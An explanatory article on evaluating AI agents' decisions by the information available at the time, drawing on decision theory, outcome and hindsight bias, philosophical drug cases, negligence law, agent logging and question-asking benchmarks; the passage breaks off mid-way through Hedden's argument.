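# Judging AI decisions in hindsight by what was knowable at the time

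## Good decisions, good results and the difference between them

Artificial-intelligence (AI) systems can now install software, move files and place orders without a person approving each step. An engineer, an accident investigator or a second AI model may later judge whether a system acted well, usually already knowing how things turned out. That knowledge makes it harder to judge the choice fairly, because the result also depends partly on events the chooser could not see or control. A result can be bad even when the choice was careful, or harmless when it was careless. The usual answer in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to rate the choice only on what the chooser knew, or could have found out, at the time.

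### The parts of a decision

GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, by Tom Spradlin of the Decision Analysis Society, defines a decision as an allocation of resources that only a further decision can reverse. Running the install command on a server is a decision, whereas "keep the server up to date" is only an objective. After the decision-maker commits to a course of action, the choice and luck together produce the outcome. *Outcome quality* is how good that result was, whatever produced it. *Decision quality* is how good the choice was, given the options and information available at the time.

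The *information set* is everything the decision-maker had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, at the moment of choice. If one simple command would have shown a warning, the warning belongs to the information set whether or not the agent ran the command, so not having looked is no excuse. Judging a decision *ex ante* means judging it on the information set alone, while judging it *ex post* means judging it with knowledge of the outcome.

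A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, chooses actions such as running a command or editing a file. Other software carries out each action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The record of observations, reasoning and actions from one run is the agent's *trajectory*, and the person or model that later scores a decision is the *evaluator*, or judge. These scores can serve as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The designer of the training must choose whether to score the final result or the quality of individual steps.

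### Where the distinction comes from

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a passage from the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who observed in 1662 that people blame a man for his bad luck even when he acted as wisely as he could given what he could foresee.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, made the point a working rule of a profession. His short version, which Stanford Engineering quotes, is that nobody can rate a decision by the outcome that follows it. INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), an account of his career by four colleagues and former students, describes a seminar he gave to General Electric executives, where a participant asked whether his theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and spent the night wondering how. He later named the practical discipline "decision analysis". Howard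 and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984) dates the name to 1963, while Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* gives 1964.

The term "decision quality" came later, from business. In 1981 Howard and three partners founded a consulting firm, the Strategic Decisions Group. Myron Tribus, a former engineering dean and long-standing client, had embraced "total quality management", W. Edwards Deming's approach to running organisations. According to INFORMS, Tribus challenged the firm's leaders about their practice and helped establish decision quality as a description of their aim. As they used it, the term also included commitment, because a large organisation can know the best action and still fail to take it. Commitment matters little to an evaluator reviewing a finished trajectory,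 since the agent has already acted.

### The expected-value standard

The standard account of a good decision fits on one line. Let *a* be an action open to the decision-maker, *s* a possible state of the world and *I* the information set. P(s | I) is the probability of state *s* given that information, and U(a, s) is the value, or utility, of taking action *a* if *s* turns out to be the true state. The good decision is the action with the largest value of

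Σₛ P(s | I) × U(a, s)

To find an action's expected value, we list the ways the world might be, multiply the action's value in each case by the probability of that case, and add up the results. We then compare the totals for different actions. The calculation doesn't include what happened afterwards.

Howard's 1968 essay, which Howard and Matheson reprint, explains why to use a weighted sum rather than, say, pick the option with the best worst case. Howard assumes that a person can rank all the possible prizes consistently, will accept some gamble between the best and worst prizes as a fair swap for one in the middle, and, of two gambles on the same pair of prizes, prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. Together with two further technical conditions, these assumptions mathematically imply that a utility function exists whose expected value ranks every gamble in the order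 the person prefers. Someone who rejects the weighted sum therefore has to reject at least one of the conditions.

Howard also held that a probability reflects someone's state of knowledge, not an objective frequency, and he adopted a notation from Edwin Jaynes's work that includes the state of information, the "given *I*", in every probability. On this view, an agent before an event and an evaluator after it may hold very different probabilities for that event without either being wrong. The evaluator makes a mistake by putting the later probability into the agent's formula.

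Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* distinguishes *right* decisions from *rational* ones. A decision is right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the decision-maker does what she has most reason to do at the time. In 1700, King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army at Narva that was about ten times the size of his own. An unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won in under two hours. Peterson calls the attack right but irrational, because the Swedes had no good reason to expect to win.

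Columbus is a harder case, and a more useful one for judging AI systems. He estimated the distance to East India at 2,300 miles when it was about 12,200, and no ship of the time could have carried enough provisions for that voyage. The trip looks defensible on his own figures. But some of his contemporaries did not share his belief that the earth was small. If their reasons count as information available to him, his decision looks much worse, and the fame he won by reaching America doesn't make it better.

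### An invented example: the update and the backup

Suppose an agent has to install an update on a company's server, and everything in its information set supports a 2% chance that the update destroys data. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Losing the data costs 100, in whatever unit the company likes. The agent can install at once, or it can make a backup first, which costs 1 and cuts the loss, if it comes, to 5. The expected costs are:

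- Install at once: 0.02 × 100 = 2.0
- Back up first: 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.1

Backing up is clearly the better decision, because its expected loss is a little over half that of skipping the backup. Yet the update succeeds in 98 of 100 cases, and then the agent that skipped the backup loses nothing, while the careful agent loses 1. An evaluator who saw only the loss from one run would nearly always prefer the reckless agent.

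| | The update goes through (98%) | The update destroys data (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Backs up first** | Good decision, good result: cost 1 | Good decision, bad result: cost 6 |
| **Installs at once** | Bad decision, good result: cost 0 | Bad decision, bad result: cost 100 |

The four cells have costs of 0, 1, 6 and 100, and the bad decision leads to both the lowest and the highest. The cell with cost 0 is the difficult one for reviewers because it holds a *silent fault*, a wrong step in a run whose final result is still correct, and they can't detect the fault from the result.

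The verdict against installing at once depends on the 2% risk. If p is the risk, the two options break even when 100p = 1 + 5p, so p = 1/95, or about 1.05%. If the agent had good evidence that the risk was 0.5%, installing at once would have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1.025 for making the backup first, and skipping the backup would be the good decision. Two agents can therefore run the same command with the same result and deserve opposite verdicts because they had different information.

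The same arithmetic helps show what "reasonable cost" means in the definition of the information set. Howard's essay uses an imaginary clairvoyant, who reveals an uncertain fact for a fee, to work out what fee would leave the decision-maker no better off than before. Here an agent that knew the answer in advance would install at once in the 98 harmless cases and incur a cost of 6 in the other two, for an expected cost of 0.12. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.1 − 0.12 = 0.98, and a real test of the update can't be worth more, because it is imperfect. An evaluator can fault the agent for ignoring a check that cost 0.01, but a check that cost 2 was not worth running, even if everyone later wished the agent had run it.

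All these figures rest on the assumption that the company is risk-neutral or, in GDRC's terms, willing to play the long-run odds. A risk-averse company would favour the backup even more strongly.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has any. Peterson's example is Louis Washkansky, who accepted the first human heart transplant in 1967, when neither he nor his surgeon could meaningfully estimate its chance of success. The choice was still easy, because refusing meant certain death and the operation could not leave him worse off. In the backup example, neither option is guaranteed to turn out at least as well as the other, so an agent with no idea of the risk could not choose on that basis.

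Decision theory in this form also needs values from outside, because it takes the aim as given and covers only how best to pursue it. John Rawls objected that some aims, such as counting the blades of grass on a courthouse lawn while terrible things happen elsewhere, are irrational in themselves. The choice of aim also matters in practice when an agent acts for somebody else. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) says that a good decision should fit the values of the organisation it is made for, and an agent that computes flawlessly with the wrong U fails that test. The guide adds that a decision should fit the facts, be practical (which includes timing and whether the people affected will accept it) and leave room to adapt when new information arrives. These requirements go beyond the formula as people usually write it, although it could cover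 much of practicality and adaptability if the list of actions and their values were full enough. The guide is as firm as Howard in separating the quality of a decision from its outcome, and it uses the poker term "resulting" for calling a play bad because it lost the hand.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Knowing how a decision turned out can distort judgments of it in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable the outcome was beforehand. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, higher or lower because of its outcome.

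The backup example shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. Suppose the careful agent makes its backup and the update succeeds. An evaluator with hindsight bias now thinks the risk was never more than 0.5%, and concludes that the backup was a waste and the agent was overcautious. That conclusion would be correct if the risk had been 0.5%, so the evaluator's only mistake is the probability. An evaluator with outcome bias may accept that the risk was 2%, and even agree that making the backup had the lower expected loss, but still mark the agent down because the backup turned out to be unnecessary. Showing this evaluator the correct probability would not change the rating.

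Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways that knowing the outcome can affect how people judge a decision. It can change how probable they think the outcome was, or it can affect their evaluation of the decision directly. To isolate the direct effect, they told subjects the odds that the decision-maker had faced (in one case, that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation). Subjects still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Outside a laboratory, both effects can occur at once, and then the errors add up.

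Considering the outcome is not always an error, though. Baron and Hershey accept treating a bad result as a clue that the decision-maker may have known something the evaluator does not. Using the outcome becomes a bias when the evaluator already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

### Why it matters for AI

Developers use verdicts on an AI system's decisions to train it, compare it with other systems and investigate incidents. A mistaken verdict used in training can have wider effects than one that ruins a human surgeon's career, because it can change how the model acts in every later run.

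As INFORMS points out, reinforcement learning builds on Richard Bellman's work and on policy iteration, an algorithm that Howard invented for his doctorate while studying which policies do best in the long run. Over enough runs, results reflect the quality of the decisions, because the rare disasters raise the careless agent's average cost to 2.0. But if a developer rewards each finished run by its cost, 98 runs in 100 favour skipping the backup, and a small batch may contain no disasters. A short test comparing two models has the same weakness, and the careless model can easily get the better score.

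Incident reviews have the opposite problem, because they start from a bad result. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. In the backup example, investigators therefore see only the right-hand column of the table, where even an agent that did everything properly has cost the company 6. They don't review the trajectories of the agents in the other column that skipped the backup without a bad result.

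## Establishing what an AI system could have known

To rate a decision on its information set, a reviewer first has to work out what was in the set. In the backup example, the verdict depended on whether the agent's evidence supported a 2% or a 0.5% risk, and a log is unlikely to contain that figure. The reviewer has to reconstruct it, which means deciding whose view of the situation counts and what information the agent could have accessed.

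### Facts, beliefs and evidence

The Philosophers' Magazine article *not knowing everything that matters* quotes three definitions of wrongness from Derek Parfit's book *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gave them decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true. Other philosophers call roughly the same positions objective, subjective and prospective.

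In the magazine's example, a baby has a piece of candy that happens to contain poison. A man who doesn't know about the poison takes the candy away for his own amusement and saves the baby's life. His act is right relative to the facts but wrong relative to his beliefs. Another man notices the label "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" but fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby keep the candy. His choice is wrong relative to his evidence, though not relative to his beliefs.

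AI agents can also act on false beliefs. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that it believes is a duplicate, but the folder holds the only copy of some files. If the agent already had a directory listing that showed different file sizes for the two folders, the deletion was wrong given its evidence, even if the belief was sincere. The same question about what the evidence supported arises when an agent in a misconfigured test mistakes real servers for simulated ones.

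An agent's beliefs alone are a poor standard for judging its decisions. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, points out that those beliefs can be crazy. An agent that never checked anything would also pass this standard, as long as it expected no trouble. The case against judging by the facts is less obvious, and philosophers usually make it with an example about drugs.

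### The three-drug case

Donald Regan introduced the structure of the case in 1980, and Frank Jackson later turned it into a story about a doctor. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses a version by Michael Zimmerman that includes probabilities. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. Drugs A and C each have, on her evidence, a 50% chance of curing him completely and a 50% chance of killing him. In fact, A would cure him completely and C would kill him, but she has no way to tell which is which.

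| Choice | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) for certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) for certain | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone thinks Jill should give drug B. On the fact-relative standard, she should give drug A, and giving B is wrong. Jill knows in advance that giving B is wrong on this standard, because she is sure that some other drug would do better. A doctor who happened to pick A by tossing a coin would meet the standard.

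On the evidence-relative standard, drug B scores 65 points higher than drug A. With these values, A becomes the better choice only if the evidence gives it more than a 14 in 15 chance (about 93%) of being the cure. On the belief-relative standard, the right choice depends on what Jill believes, so she ought to give A if she misremembered the literature and felt certain that A was safe.

Mason reports that Fred Feldman describes a case with the same structure and still insists that the right act is the one that is in fact best. She agrees that the example alone proves nothing, but she thinks people use "right" for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can naturally say that the other drug would have been right, because she wants to do better next time. The patient can just as naturally say that Jill was right to play safe. A reviewer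 of an AI system needs to ask which act would in fact have been best, in order to repair the system, and whether the act was right given what the system could have known, in order to rate the decision.

Smith objects that the argument against the fact-relative standard also works against the evidence-relative one. In her example, a doctor named Harry can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He has no probabilities, but he knows that the worst possible result is −30 without treatment and −110 or −160 with it. A reliable senior colleague tells him, without giving figures, that leaving the tremor alone does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still leave it alone, since the treatments could leave the patient without the use of a hand. So Harry, like Jill, does something sensible that he knows is wrong by the standard in question.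 Smith concludes that this kind of argument cannot show that any one standard is the only correct one.

Harry's case also shows why it matters whose evidence the reviewer uses. The colleague had evidence that Harry couldn't get. Mason replies that the example fails if the standard uses Harry's own beliefs, because what is best given the colleague's information may not be best given Harry's. A reviewer with better data and more time is in the colleague's position. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available *to her*. Only evidence that was available to the decision-maker belongs in an information set.

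### What "available" can mean for an AI agent

A reviewer can most easily establish what text was in the agent's *context*, the input the model receives when it chooses an action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an activity log as a record of all an agent's inputs and outputs, and favours a log for each component of the system. With such a log, a reviewer can check whether the input to the step in question contained a warning. The input to that exact step matters because agent software often drops or summarises older text in long runs, so a warning from step 3 may be gone by step 300.

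Many logs record less than this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. A reviewer can then tell that the agent looked, but not what it found. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable, and proposes measuring the two properties separately. Companies may also redact logs for privacy or delete them after a while to reduce storage costs.

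Documents also change, so someone who opens the manual today may find a warning that its editors added after the accident. *ContextNest* (2026) proposes a trace record of which version of a document the agent used, when the agent used it, and when the document was last edited. For tool results, the record includes a hash, a short code computed from the content. The hash can confirm that a saved copy matches what the agent received, but it can't be used to rebuild a lost original. Agents that keep memories between sessions need a similar record. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, auditors without one can inspect only the current memory and have to guess which entry led to the action.

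Files and tools that the agent *could* have opened are harder to establish, because the log records only what the agent did. The reviewer also needs the list of available tools, the contents of the directories and the agent's permissions at that moment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that incident reports should document the identity behind each tool call, since an agent working on behalf of a user has that user's access, while an agent with its own identity may have different permissions. Without that record, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent could have opened a file it didn't read. The company that runs a tool may also hold logs that the company deploying the agent does not. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), deployers' logs are likely to show more about how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and tool providers' logs are likely to show more about the tool's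 own effects.

*Brain API* (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn about alternatives from an ordinary record. The paper compares its own decision record with an *admission log*, written by a checker that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. The test used six questions an auditor might ask, including whether a permitted alternative was available. The admission log was enough to answer two of them, and the paper's own record was enough to answer all six. The perfect score is weak evidence because the system's designers also designed the test. But the admission log's low score has a convincing explanation: a checker that receives only one proposal has no alternatives to record.

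Logs don't record which facts a model learned in training. A reviewer can test whether it knew a particular fact by asking the same version about it in a new session, in neutral words. Consistently correct answers suggest that the fact was available to the model, but don't show that it would have recalled the fact in the middle of a long task. A newer version is a poor substitute because it may have been trained on information from after the decision. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the reviewer may have no way to find out what it knew.

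The agent could have learned something by asking only if someone was there to answer. Message logs, the task instructions and the deadline can show whether the agent had a channel to a person, permission to interrupt and time to wait. They don't show what the person would have said. The reviewer can ask the person now, but that person knows how things turned out, which may affect the answer.

Finally, an agent may have every premise it needs and fail to put them together, like the man with the poison label. Timestamps and processing limits show how much time it had. Saved reasoning shows what the model wrote down, which may not be what drove the choice, and *Auditable Agents* excludes the model's internal states from its unit of audit. The most informative check is probably to run the same model many times from the same input. If 19 runs in 20 reach the right conclusion, it was well within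 the model's ability and the original run was a lapse. If none do, the model could not realistically have reached it. The decision may still be poor, because Mason's standard is what a *reasonable* agent would believe in the circumstances, and a model can fall short of that in every run.

### The duty to inquire

An agent sometimes has a duty to look before it acts. As with the clairvoyant's fee in the backup example, looking is worthwhile if the expected gain from it is greater than the cost. For any inquiry, perfect or not, let *r* be a possible answer. The expected gain is

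Σᵣ P(r | I) × (best expected value given I and r) − (best expected value given I alone)

Suppose Jill could order a blood test that shows for certain which drug is the complete cure. Without the test, her best choice is drug B, worth 40. With it, she can always give the complete cure, worth 50. The test is therefore worth 10, and she should order it if it costs less than that. Its value is this low, even though a wrong drug would kill John, because drug B is already safe and the test only lets her replace a partial cure with a complete one. If drug B did not exist, her best choice without the test would be to give no drug, and the test would be worth 50.

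The test's accuracy also matters. If the test is right only 90% of the time, giving the drug it indicates is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, less than the 40 for drug B. Jill would give B whatever the result, so the test is worthless to her even if it is free. At 96% accuracy, following the test is worth 44, so the test adds 4. A reviewer who finds a skipped check should ask whether any result would have changed the action before calling the omission a fault.

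American negligence law has a well-known rule of the same kind. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. (P is the probability before the accident, which jurors have to estimate after hearing about the accident.)

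The backup has a burden of 1 and reduces the loss by 95 if the update destroys the data, which has a probability of 0.02. Under Hand's rule, skipping the backup is negligent because 1 is less than 0.02 × 95 = 1.9. The difference of 0.9 equals the difference in expected value between the two options, because Hand's rule is equivalent to comparing expected values when a precaution directly reduces the loss.

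The two tests can give different results for inquiries. Suppose Jill gambles on drug A when a perfect blood test would have cost 30. The wrong drug means death instead of a cure, a loss of 150 with probability 0.5, so Hand's product is 75. That is more than the test's cost, so under Hand's rule she was careless to skip it. But testing first would have been worth 50 − 30 = 20, and drug B was worth 40 with no test at all. She was certainly careless, but her mistake was to pass over drug B. A reviewer who wrote "should have tested" would be recommending the second-best precaution.

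### Fixing the required questions in advance

Before any agent acts, the designers of an evaluation can decide what it will have to find out. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a framework built on this idea. "Artificial wisdom" means only that a system keeps or changes its recommendations appropriately as conditions change, and implies nothing about consciousness. In the framework, a language model gives advice in a scripted six-stage scenario. Nobody carries out the advice, so it does not cause later events in the script.

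For each scenario, a panel of two domain specialists, two representatives of affected people and two ethical or institutional reviewers writes down the admissible actions, the necessary safeguards and the questions that a system must ask. A second team tries to break this specification with unusual actions, missing information and changed deadlines. The specification is then frozen before any model is tested. If a model proposes a good action that nobody thought of, judges can admit it in a blinded review. A substantive change to the specification invalidates the affected results.

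At each stage the model gives an action, a public justification and a statement of its uncertainty. Three raters check each part against the specification, and an inadmissible action fails even if its justification is fluent. They score the response only on the *actual history*, meaning the information released so far plus the scripted answers to any questions the model asked. If the model issues a consequential directive without asking a required question, it receives a *procedural failure* and the response counts as inadequate, even if the missing information turns up later. The raters never score the model as though it had known the answer to a question it didn't ask, and they don't mark a justified decision inadequate because of hidden facts or later outcomes.

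Piran's worked example is a request to release research data when the rules allow only aggregate figures. The model should at first withhold individual participants' records and propose a checked aggregate, then permit the aggregate once it meets the release conditions. A sponsor's demand for the original file should not change the decision. An audit then finds that someone might reconstruct the individual records from the aggregate, and the model should pause the release until a review confirms a corrected version. The earlier permission remains adequate after the audit because the risk wasn't in the history when the model gave permission. In a variant, the model could have obtained permission before the deadline but didn't try, which is a procedural failure. A model that withholds everything responds adequately to only one of the three changes that call for a new decision.

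The framework is a proposal that nobody has validated yet. Piran ran three simplified simulations of its statistics. Piran also reports 71 evaluation records from a clinical study that used an earlier rubric without reference specifications, but states that these records don't validate the new instrument. The planned study would need 24,576 trajectories and up to 1.24 million ratings. It would label decisions by their expected consequences over a set of possible events fixed in advance, regardless of which event occurred, and later tests of decision quality could do the same.

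The framework also needs a script. In a real deployment, nobody has registered the required questions unless the operator wrote them into the agent's instructions ("ask before deleting anything"). If the operator did, a reviewer can find a procedural failure in the log in much the same way.

### Failing to ask and failing to solve

A bad plan may come from an agent that never asked for a crucial fact, or from one that had every fact and solved the problem badly. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks that separates these two failures. The agent receives a request, such as planning the morning's rides, along with incomplete records. An operator holds the missing facts and answers only questions about specific objects, not general ones such as "any other constraints?" The agent submits an initial plan and can revise it up to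 twice if the operator rejects it. The score is a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out.

Each model also does every task with all the facts supplied at the start. The *asking gap* is the loss of the initial plan when the model has to ask, minus its loss when the model already has all the facts.

Tang and colleagues measure which questions were worth asking by computing a *regret* for each hidden fact. They consider the case where the fact holds and the case where it doesn't, choose the plan whose worse case is best, and record the loss in that worse case. The calculation needs no probabilities, which would suit someone in Harry's position. If one plan is optimal in both cases, the regret is zero and asking about the fact can't improve the decision. In one task, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return according to the records, but the operator knows that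 it must be back by 10:00. The regret for this fact is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records and 0.007 for one that has learned all the other hidden facts. A reviewer therefore needs to know what an agent had already learned to judge whether it should have asked a question.

Many of the important facts have a *twin*, a fact that has the same form but is about another object and doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that knows what matters should learn the important facts much more often than their twins.

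| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it must ask | Loss with all facts | Asking gap | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.603 | 0.029 | 0.574 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.797 | 0.058 | 0.739 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.819 | 0.258 | 0.561 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.979 | 0.173 | 0.807 | 3% | 0% |

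For all four models, missing information hurt performance more than weak problem-solving did. GPT-6.1 Sol almost always planned well when it had the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its initial plan was unworkable on 58% of the tasks. Asking more questions wasn't enough to fix this. On a group of 17 larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions on average but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

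Someone who reviewed only the final plans would underestimate how poorly the models had inquired, because revisions hid much of the problem. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans, since a rejection is evidence that something is wrong.

The results come from one run per task with a simulated operator, which Tang and colleagues calibrated on 79 sessions with 19 people. The asking gap doesn't measure fault, because the loss is fact-relative and the operator may send at most 15 messages, so even an excellent questioner might miss something on a large task. Tang and colleagues suggest an agent that picks its questions by regret as a baseline, which would help show how much of the gap was avoidable. In the human sessions, 43% of people's replies after a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, so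 a reviewer shouldn't assume that contact with a person would have brought out the answer.

### How far "knowable" can stretch

After an accident, a determined reviewer can nearly always find a file the agent could have opened or a question it could have asked, and each of these steps looks as if it would have taken little effort. If that is enough to put a fact into the information set, the set grows until it contains everything relevant. The evidence-relative standard then gives the same verdicts as the fact-relative one, and Jill is at fault for not having discovered the role of blood type.

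This reasoning counts only the one check that would have helped, which the agent could not have identified beforehand. Suppose that in the backup example one of 200 files settles whether the update is safe, nothing marks out that file, and opening each file subtracts 0.01 from the value of the outcome. An agent that opened files in random order would need about 100 tries on average, losing about 1.0. Perfect knowledge was worth only 0.98, so the agent did well to make the backup without opening the files. But if one file had been named "known problems with this update", the agent would have had no excuse for ignoring it. A reviewer who says that an agent should have known something ought to be able to point to the cue, in the trajectory before the action, that made the check worthwhile.

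Mason sets a similar limit on reasoning. Her standard is a reasonable agent, who is only good enough at estimating probabilities and at seeing what is at stake. She accepts that this leaves the standard somewhat vague. She rejects full rationality as the standard because it demands too much of real agents, and because a fully rational agent would never end up in many of the situations real agents face.

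The vagueness is a bigger problem with AI agents than with doctors because the cost of looking varies so much between systems. If opening a file costs 0.0001 instead of 0.01, reading all 200 costs 0.02, and the agent should have read them. A reviewer therefore needs to know what looking cost that agent at the time, since a search that was unreasonable for one generation of agents may be required of the next.

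## What an outcome can show about the decision behind it

Even a reviewer who can't reconstruct what information an agent had usually knows how the run turned out. Whether that result should change their verdict on the decision depends on what else they know. The result may be the best evidence left if the log is lost, but a reviewer with a complete log should usually ignore it.

### When the reviewer can see only the result

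Suppose a reviewer knows whether an agent's action failed, but not what the agent knew or why it acted. Suppose good decisions fail 5% of the time, bad ones fail 20% of the time, and half of all decisions are bad. Out of 200 decisions, 5 of the 100 good ones and 20 of the 100 bad ones fail. Bad decisions account for 20 of the 25 failures, so one failure raises the probability that a decision was bad from 50% to 80%. They also account for 80 of the 175 successes, so one success lowers that probability only to about 46%.

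The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of a bad decision after the result = odds before × P(result | bad decision) / P(result | good decision)

The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 for a failure and 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 for a success. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio for a success is close to 1 because most bad decisions succeed too.

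Maggie Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, uses the same reasoning to argue that American courts are too quick to call outcomes irrelevant. She begins with *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Nobody could replay the movement, so the absence of a weapon was a clue to what the officer had seen. A reviewer has much the same problem when a log has a gap at the crucial step. Baron and Hershey point out that such clues are most useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

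The answer of 80% also depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one decision in ten is bad, the same failure raises the probability of a bad decision to 31%, so a good decision with bad luck is still the more likely explanation. The right starting odds are hard to find when every case under review is a failure. Wittlin discusses this problem for negligence suits, all of which involve an alleged injury. The injury doesn't help distinguish one suit from another, but defendants in these suits are more likely to have been careless than people in general. Few of the drivers who change lanes on a given day are negligent, but the share is much larger among those who hit another car. Similarly, a reviewer of incident files can start from the odds of a bad decision across all runs and multiply by the likelihood ratio, or start from the rate of bad decisions in past incidents. Multiplying the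 odds from past incidents by the likelihood ratio would count the failure twice.

The size and kind of loss can be better evidence about a decision than the fact that it failed. Wittlin compares three advisers who were each asked for a safe investment and whose choices lost 2%, 40% and 99% of their value. Competent advisers often lose 2%, so that loss is weak evidence of negligence, while the 99% loss suggests fraud. A fatal heart attack after surgery is a worse result than a sponge left inside the patient, but the sponge is better evidence of malpractice because careful surgeons hardly ever leave one behind.

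In the backup example, the update is equally likely to destroy the data whether or not the agent made a backup. The destruction alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about which option the agent chose. The size of the loss does, because only an agent with no backup can lose 100. To judge whether skipping the backup was unreasonable, the reviewer also needs to know what the agent's evidence supported.

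### When the reviewer has the whole information set

Let *I* again be the information set, *a* the action, *o* the outcome and *Q* the quality of the decision. Under the expected-value standard, *Q* is a function of *I* and *a* (together with the values that the agent was supposed to serve, which are taken here as fixed). Someone who knows both can work out *Q* without knowing anything else, so

P(Q | I, a, o) = P(Q | I, a)

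Wittlin gives the example of a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at a casino roulette table. The chance of losing is 52.6%, and everyone knows it. Whether he wins or loses has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent, because a win is just as likely in a world where people consider such bets acceptable as in one where they don't.

She makes the same point about weighing costs against benefits. One treatment costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, and another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. If the patient dies, a court that already knew these figures learns nothing from the death about which treatment was the right balance of cost and benefit.

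The equation assumes that the reviewer has all of *I* and can correctly work out what it supports. The second assumption often fails. Wittlin describes a defendant who claims that a man's face and posture made her think he was about to stab her. Even with a photograph of that moment, jurors may be poor judges of how a reasonable person on the scene would have read his face and posture. If the man turns out to have had a knife, that is some evidence that her reading was sound.

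To illustrate the exception, suppose a reviewer of the backup case has every file the agent had but can't decide whether the files support a 2% risk or a 0.5% risk. The reviewer gives each reading a probability of one half, so the average estimate is 1.25%. Then the update destroys the data. If risk estimates drawn from such files are generally accurate, this result was four times as likely on the 2% reading. The probability of that reading therefore rises to 80%, and the average estimate rises to 1.7%. If the update had left the data intact, the average would have fallen only to about 1.24%. The result doesn't change how good the decision was, but the reviewer has learned something about how to read the files. It doesn't support a reviewer's claim, made afterward, that the risk was obviously 10%.

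### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational updating of this kind. He defines hindsight bias without assuming that it is a mistake. You show it if, knowing that a hypothesis is true, you think someone's earlier evidence supported it more strongly than you would have thought without knowing.

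Hedden's first argument is about evidence that the reviewer hasn't seen. It assumes that outsiders rarely have all the evidence the decision-maker had. A juror in a case about a train derailment may read expert testimony and an official warning about the track, but a long-time railway employee has years of observations that no briefing can convey. The argument also assumes that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. Hedden thinks that denying this leads towards general scepticism. If both assumptions hold, learning of the derailment makes it more likely that the unseen evidence pointed towards one. The inference would fail if, say, a demon had been planting misleading evidence.

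His second argument applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence:

1. A reviewer can have a body of evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports a hypothesis.
2. The reviewer should think the hypothesis more likely to be true if the evidence supports it strongly than if it supports it weakly.
3. Positive relevance runs both ways. If A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable.
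4. So learning that the hypothesis is true should make the reviewer more confident that the evidence supported it strongly.

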